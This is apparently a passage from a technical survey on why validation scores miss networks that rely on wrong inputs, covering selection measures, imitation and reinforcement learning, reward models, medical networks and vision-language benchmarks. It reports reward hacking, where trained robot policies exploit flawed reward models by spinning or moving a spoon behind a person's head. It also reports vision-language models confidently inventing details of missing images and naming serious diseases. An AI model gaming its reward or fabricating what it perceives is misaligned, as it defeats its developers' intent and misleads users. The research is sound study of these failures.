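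The tasks were to predict two properties of molecules, the performance of variants of two proteins, and the response of cancer cells to drugs. In most tasks, the final test data, which represent deployment, differed systematically from the training data. The drug test, for instance, used compounds absent from training.

Nagarsekar and colleagues compared validation loss with the largest Hessian eigenvalue and with their own measure, an average of the squared activations inside the network. A bound relates this measure to the Hessian. In the table, "rank agreement" is the correlation between the candidates' order on validation loss and their order on deployment loss. The other columns show how well the chosen network performed in deployment, after networks with mostly inactive units had been removed.

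| Task and performance measure | Rank agreement | Validation loss | Activation measure | Largest eigenvalue | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule's affinity for fat (mean error, lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Amylase protein (rank correlation, higher is better) | 0.01 | 0.011 | −0.010 | −0.062 | −0.015 |
| Hydrophobic-core protein (rank correlation, higher is better) | −0.10 | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.312 |
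| Drug response (correlation, higher is better) | 0.19 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.480 |

The first row shows that validation can still be useful when the distribution changes. In the other three rows, validation loss was a poor predictor of how the candidates ranked in deployment, but the two alternatives were no better.

On the molecular tasks, the activation measure did correlate with the generalisation gap (deployment loss minus training loss), at about 0.16 to 0.35 after adjusting for architecture and learning rate. But a network with a small gap can still perform badly. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30 has a deployment loss of 0.40, while one with a training loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.10 has a deployment loss of 0.45. Choosing the network with the smaller gap would select the second, which performs worse in deployment.

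On the hydrophobic-core task, sharper minima went with lower deployment loss among networks with the same architecture (correlation −0.76), the opposite of what a preference for flat minima assumes. Every protein variant in the deployment data outperformed every variant in the training data, so the networks had to extrapolate. The best network in deployment was typically four times as wide as the network with the lowest validation loss and had about twice its learning rate.

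Before inactive networks were removed, the activation measure chose a network with a lower squared error than validation loss did in all 20 amylase replications. But the typical chosen network was useless for ranking protein variants, which is the purpose of the task. In that network, 99.8% of the hidden units were inactive on every example checked, and the output was nearly constant. Such a network has low activations and low curvature because it has learned almost nothing. Its squared error was low only because predicting the training average was hard to beat on the deployment data.

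Nagarsekar and colleagues also added each candidate's rank on validation loss to its rank on the activation measure, much as Martius and Lampert combine two ranks. This lowered deployment error in three of their four main comparisons and raised it on the hydrophobic-core task. After they removed the inactive networks, only one of the three improvements remained statistically significant, but the increase in error on the hydrophobic-core task did too.

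None of these tasks has a known distractor, so the study doesn't test whether any measure detects reliance on one. It does show that a correlation with generalisation is not enough to justify a selection rule. Anyone who uses low curvature or low activation to choose a network should at least check that its outputs vary and that most of its units are active.

### Loss barriers between networks

Instead of giving each network a score, a developer can sort the candidates into groups that may have learned different rules. One way is to average the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the barrier between them is the largest value, over α between 0 and 1, of

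L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

If the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.3 and their equal mixture has a loss of 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) defines the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any part of the line between the two networks.

One study measured the convexity gap between copies of the language model BERT that developers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Based on their convexity gaps on ordinary validation data, the copies fell into two clusters. Networks in the smaller cluster tended to judge that a second sentence followed from the first if it reused the same words, even when the order changed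 the meaning. Those in the larger cluster did better on such pairs. A network's position relative to the two clusters predicted its accuracy on these pairs much better than sharpness did.

A developer cannot tell from the clusters alone which rule is right. Juneja and colleagues identified them with test sentences that other researchers had written to expose known mistakes. Neither cluster was better on all of these sentences. The larger one was more prone to another mistake, accepting any complete phrase from the first sentence, such as concluding from "If the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked. The developer can still save effort by examining one or two networks from each cluster instead of the whole pool.

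Two networks can have no barrier between them and still use different inputs. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, so mixing the weights of two such classifiers never gives a higher loss than the corresponding average of their losses. The Gaussian classifiers with a = 0 and a = 0.3 therefore have no barrier between them, although only one uses the distractor. Scimeca and colleagues also found curved paths of almost zero training loss between networks that used different cues.

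Barriers can also appear for unrelated reasons. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and the reordered copy can produce a network with high loss. The method therefore best suits networks that started from the same pretrained weights, as the BERT networks did.

### Blurring the inputs of a converged network

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for training images that do not fit a shortcut. Kumar expects a converged network to classify most training images by a shared rule, such as one based on the background, and to memorise the exceptions one by one. Memorised answers should be more fragile, so Kumar blurs every training image and flags those for which the network's answer changes.

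The test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, where most backgrounds match the bird. Blurring flagged 70.7% of the land birds on water and 69.6% of the water birds on land. Among birds on their usual backgrounds, it flagged 7.3% of land birds and 3.5% of water birds. Images with the usual backgrounds still made up 293 of the 462 flagged because they are much more common in the dataset.

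Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained a network, sampling equally from the four resulting groups. Based on the study's counts, this raised the share of water birds on land from 1.2% of the training examples to about 13%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups. Average accuracy also rose, from 85.8% to 88.9%.

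The procedure needs no group labels, but using blur still assumes that the distractor will survive it. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird and leaves the colour and coarse layout of the background. If the distractor were a small watermark, blurring might instead erase it and change the answers on ordinary images. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and did not vary the amount of blur.

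Kumar used the flagged images to rebalance training, not to select between trained networks. A developer could try flagging validation images the same way and comparing candidates on the flagged ones. But a network has not memorised validation images, so the explanation for why blurring finds the exceptions doesn't apply to them. The flagged set might also differ between candidates.

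## Checking policies, reward models and vision-language models

Networks that drive cars, score behaviour or answer questions about pictures can also depend on the wrong input channel. Their held-out scores don't show this, for much the same reasons as in image classification, but the test that reveals it depends on what the network does.

### Policies that imitate an expert

A policy is a network that chooses actions based on what it observes. In imitation learning, developers record an expert, such as a human driver, and train a policy to predict the expert's action from each observation. The held-out score is the policy's loss on recorded moments outside the training set.

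The expert's previous action is often a strong distractor. Suppose the expert is a driver who switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds on average. In a recording with ten frames a second, the action changes in about one frame out of 50, so a policy that just repeats the previous action gets 98% of held-out frames right. When that policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so if it starts off not braking, it will never brake.

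De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, added the previous action to the inputs of five simulated control tasks. In the video game Pong, they showed it as a small white digit on the screen. They compared policies trained on these inputs with policies of the same architecture trained on the same demonstrations without the previous action. Both kinds of policy reached almost zero validation error. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit had a lower validation loss but played worse, so selecting by validation loss would have picked the wrong policy.

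The same thing happens with more natural inputs. De Haan and colleagues cite *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which compared driving policies trained in the game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions. The policy with this history had a lower validation loss (0.834 against 0.989). However, it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though collision counts varied a lot.

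Recordings alone may not show which inputs the expert used. In a simulated task called MountainCar, two inputs that affected the expert's choice shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the action, and the distractor shared 0.65 bits. A standard remedy is to measure how much information each input adds about the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs then added less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine the current inputs. Anyone relying on this test would wrongly conclude that the expert used none of them.

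De Haan and colleagues therefore choose among policies by running them. They first train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. For each training example, a random list G of zeros and ones determines which inputs are set to zero. The network also receives G, which distinguishes a removed input from one whose value is really zero. With n inputs, the network contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each possible list. They then run the network with different lists, record the total reward of each run, and fit a linear regression that predicts reward from G. They use the regression to choose which lists to try next, and the list with the highest predicted reward gives the final policy.

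In MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), this took tens of runs and correctly removed the previous action from the policy's inputs. Asking the expert what to do where the policies disagreed also helped in these two tasks, but not in the video games.

The method works best if each input represents one thing. For Pong, the researchers trained another network to compress each frame into 30 numbers, which separated the digit from the ball and paddles fairly well. When they mixed MountainCar's inputs together, so that each number contained some of the previous action, the reward after 30 runs fell from −137 to −145. When the method used 20 questions to the expert instead of the runs, the reward fell from −140 to −165. Running many candidate policies also requires a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator.

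### Which colour channel an agent uses

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, often called an agent, by rewarding it for results instead of showing it how an expert acts. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned to look for a colour rather than a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a more specific explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

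The agent receives the maze image as red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so on a black background a yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, and an agent can find it using either one. An agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it will go to the yellow gem whatever it has learned about shapes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes and measured its competence by the average number of steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, and one that moves at random needs 96. To find out which channel each agent used, they put a red line and a green line in the same maze. An agent can step on one object by accident on its way to another. This happened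 about 20% of the time with an invisible object, so they treated reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

The agents split roughly evenly between red and green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Those that preferred green remained competent in this test, while those that preferred red were somewhat slower. All the agents had learned to reach the yellow line, so a test with yellow lines would not have shown these differences.

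The colour channel explains only part of the agents' preferences. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the red line and the yellow gem. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape too.

In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, a developer who trains ten has about a 2% chance of seeing it. Testing a few seeds is therefore no substitute for testing the agent the developer plans to use. However, the mazes were small and the colours pure, and cues in real images are rarely confined to one colour channel.

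### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores behaviour. Developers train it on pairs of recorded behaviours, called trajectories, after a person has said which of the two is better. They then train a policy to get the highest score. If r(A) and r(B) are the total scores of two trajectories, the usual assumption is that the person prefers B with probability

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

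The held-out score is the share of new pairs in which the better trajectory gets the higher total.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They generated preferences from a known "true" reward function instead of asking a person. They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from new trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

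| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward given to each policy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the reward model itself was wrong. In all three tasks, it scored the worse policy higher than the successful one. If the policy had failed only because its training went badly, the reward model would still have scored the successful policy higher.

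In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and a penalty for large movements, but the reward model also received the speed of each joint. In the training data, speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, and the model learned a small positive weight for it.

Such a weight can pass the held-out test. Suppose the learned reward at each step is minus the distance to the target plus 0.05 times the speed. If distances in the recordings differ by up to 0.5 and speeds by up to 1, speed can change the score by at most 0.05, so it rarely affects which trajectory scores higher. But a policy that spins at a speed of 20 gains 1.0 per step, which is more than it could lose by ignoring the target. Network B's use of brightness did no harm until the camera changed, whereas with a reward model, training the policy is enough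 to cause harm, because training favours whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour far outside the recordings.

Removing the distractor inputs greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, where the problem involved a relevant input, the signed difference between spoon and mouth. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to give higher reward to a lower signed difference instead of a smaller distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Resampling only the distractor inputs would not have revealed this problem.

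Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing input harmed the reward model rather than the policy.

Validation accuracy was also a poor way to choose between reward models. In experiments with noisy preferences, Tien and colleagues found that models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer pairs. Compared with rewards learned from clean preferences, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward on the training behaviour but further from it on the behaviour of the resulting policies.

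A developer can test a reward model by training a policy on it and comparing the reward model's scores for that policy and for behaviour known to be good. Without a true reward function, someone has to watch what the policy does. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for departing from the training behaviour, but performance got worse because the policy exploited the penalty.

### Hospital records and medical images

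Developers of medical networks often know which conditions will change, such as the camera or the hospital's routine. D'Amour and colleagues ran stress tests, which evaluate a network on inputs designed to check a particular requirement. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups, which is similar to measuring worst-group accuracy. A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. A contrastive test changes one thing in each example and compares the outputs, as the label-flip rate does.

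One network predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Every six hours, it processes a hospital patient's record, including blood tests and the time of day. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, while those staff are watching more closely may have extra tests at other times. The timing and choice of tests therefore help predict injury, but they depend on the hospital's practices, which could change.

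D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three architectures, on data from a collection of 703,782 patients' records. On ordinary test data, the networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 0-to-100 scale suited to rare events. The researchers then shifted the recorded times by a fixed number of hours, and in a further test also removed every blood test outside a basic panel. Scores fell and differed more between networks, especially after both changes. Two networks that differed only in their seeds reacted very differently to the same changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one network were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

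In a preliminary result, a network trained without the time of day scored the same on ordinary data as the networks trained with it. The time was therefore unnecessary for that score, but the other networks used it. The evidence about blood tests is less clear, because the removed tests also carry medical information. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, so even the time does not reflect hospital routine alone.

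Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. The new camera set had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable predicted probabilities on the four familiar types of camera but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

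The results for skin photographs are weaker. The accuracy of ten networks varied more on some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four skin types tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is not strong evidence across four tests.

A network that passes one stress test may fail another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks whose ordinary accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would do well on corrupted images, and in their language experiments, the results of different stress tests were mostly weakly related. A developer therefore needs a separate test for each change that matters. Averaging many networks is not a safe alternative, because some of them may behave badly under the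 new conditions.

### Sleep recordings and attention weights

Some networks compute weights that seem to show how much they rely on each input channel. Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2026), in *AnySleep*, trained a network to identify sleep stages from any number of channels of electrical recordings of the brain and eyes. At 13 points in the network, an attention module gives each channel a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to combine the channels.

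Grieger and colleagues trained the network three times. On each test dataset, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.012 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, where the average score was about 0.8. But in 614 recordings with one eye channel and three brain channels, a module could give most of its attention weight to one channel in one run and to another in the next. Some modules put up to 88% of their average weight on a single channel. Averaged over all 13 modules, though, the four channels had similar weights in every run.

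These patterns suggest, but do not prove, that the three networks rely on the channels differently. An attention weight multiplies a channel's internal features, so the channel's effect also depends on how much those features vary. Suppose a module computes 0.9h₁ + 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ have standard deviations of 0.1 and 5. The weighted features then have standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.5, so channel 2 has more than five times the effect of channel 1 despite having a ninth of the weight. Later layers can also discard part of the result or receive the same channel through another module.

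Removing channels gives more direct evidence. The network scored 0.771 with six brain channels and one eye channel, between 0.726 and 0.760 with two channels, depending on which two, and 0.710 with only one brain channel from the back of the head. Training had randomly varied the available channels, so the network had already been trained on inputs with some missing. No single channel was essential, though the network may still have used them all.

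Grieger and colleagues averaged these scores over the three runs, so the scores do not show whether the runs relied on different channels. A developer could find out by swapping one channel between people's recordings and measuring each run's label-flip rate.

### Whether a benchmark requires the image

A vision-language model receives an image and a text, usually a question about the image. The model is supposed to use the image, but the question alone may give away the answer. A high score therefore does not show that the model uses the image well. The benchmark may not require the image, so that even a model with excellent vision could get the same score without it. Or the benchmark may require the image, but the model may use it badly, for example by relying on the general scene instead of the object in question. Removing the images tests whether the benchmark requires them, but testing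 how the model uses them requires changing the images and seeing whether the answers change as they should.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models from 2025. They define a model's mirage-score as its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

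The mirage-score is not corrected for guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage-score of 71%, even if the text of the questions contains no clues to the answers. One of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes/no questions. For three of the others, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images. The following accuracies are calculated from those counts.

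| Benchmark and accuracy from guessing | GPT-5.1, with and without images | Gemini-2.5-Pro, with and without | Gemini-3-Pro, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), 20% | 61.5%, 43.8% | 63.5%, 44.9% | 68.8%, 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), 20% | 65.5%, 43.9% | 65.9%, 49.2% | 77.8%, 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), 25% | 76.0%, 47.9% | 68.0%, 49.6% | 81.0%, 44.6% |

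All nine accuracies without images are well above chance, so the question text clearly helps the models answer. But the mirage-scores range from 47% to 75%, mostly below the reported average. Subtracting chance accuracy before dividing lowers GPT-5.1's MicroVQA score from 71% to 57% and Gemini-3-Pro's from 47% to 25%.

The best evidence that a visual benchmark is flawed is a high score from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat all the leading vision-language models, and on average it scored more than 10% higher than radiologists. Since it never received an image, its score must come from patterns in the questions and answers. This result does not show whether the other models used the same patterns.

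The wording of the prompt also affects scores on a test without images. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it did not. A benchmark that passes a test with the guessing prompt may therefore still have questions that models can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left 23–26% of the questions in the three benchmarks above. The procedure would remove many questions even if their text held no clues to the answer, because three models guessing independently among five options have a 49% chance of at least one correct answer. It also keeps questions whose wording leads all the models to a wrong answer, so the remaining questions may be unusually misleading. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped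 ranks after the removal. Their scores were only one or two points apart on about 430 and 510 questions, which is within the margin of error.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used a rule that depends less on luck. They had each of five models answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the images. They then removed every question for which more than half of the answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions, which was 40.7% of the total. Average accuracy from the text alone was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects.

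They also removed questions that almost every model got right and questions with faulty answers. On the remaining 31%, the average score of 27 models was 20.3% lower, but the models ranked in almost the same order (correlation 0.98). Questions that do not require the image can thus greatly inflate scores without much changing the ranking of very different models. The correlation is weaker evidence about the order of two models with nearly equal scores. The two rankings also agree partly because the remaining questions were in the original set.

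Not all benchmarks have this weakness. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks, with the original questions and four new versions of each. Six small models whose weights anyone can download answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Across all versions, their accuracy without images was about 1–9%.

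These results differ from those of Yuan and colleagues even though AI2D is one of the 21 sources, probably partly because of the form of the questions. Singla and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and the low scores suggest that the tested models had no list of options to choose from. They also tested only small models without images, and larger ones may know more of the answers. Their result shows that these models need the image to answer these questions, but it does not show that other benchmarks require images.

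### Whether a model uses the image

A model that can answer from the text alone may still use the image when one is provided, so Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. To find out how a model uses an image, a tester has to keep the question fixed and change the image.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. Without the photographs, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so POPE does require the image. But when the researchers blacked out three quarters of each photograph, accuracy was still 76–81%, which they interpret as a sign that the score barely depends on visual detail.

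That conclusion does not follow from accuracy alone. Suppose half of the questions are about objects that are present, and a model answers "no" unless it can see the object. It gets every question about an absent object right, so it reaches 80% accuracy if it finds 60% of the present objects in the visible quarter. It could do this because some objects are large and others are easy to recognise from a small part.

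Changing the object itself is more informative. Lan and colleagues took photographs containing the object and blacked out exactly its pixels. The models still answered that the object was present in 67–94% of cases, compared with 93–99% with the original photographs. But the outline of the blacked-out area could reveal the object. Covering a whole rectangle around it lowered the range to 44–84%.

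An image-editing model then replaced the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases. For example, a model that relies on the scene may report a glove that has been removed from a baseball field, because gloves are likely there. Some "yes" answers could be correct if the photograph contained another object of the same kind, but that is unlikely to explain the whole range, because all the models answered the same questions.

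Lan and colleagues measured the difference between the models' log-probabilities for "yes" and "no". This difference fell when they covered or replaced the object, even in many cases where the answer stayed "yes". The models therefore did use the object, but often not enough to outweigh the rest of the scene.

Removing the image entirely also tests what happens if an upload fails. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a possible answer and withheld the photographs. Six of the seven models almost never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 open-ended questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis, Gemini-3-Pro often named a serious disease. A benchmark that always supplies the image cannot reveal this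 fault, so developers need to test for it separately.
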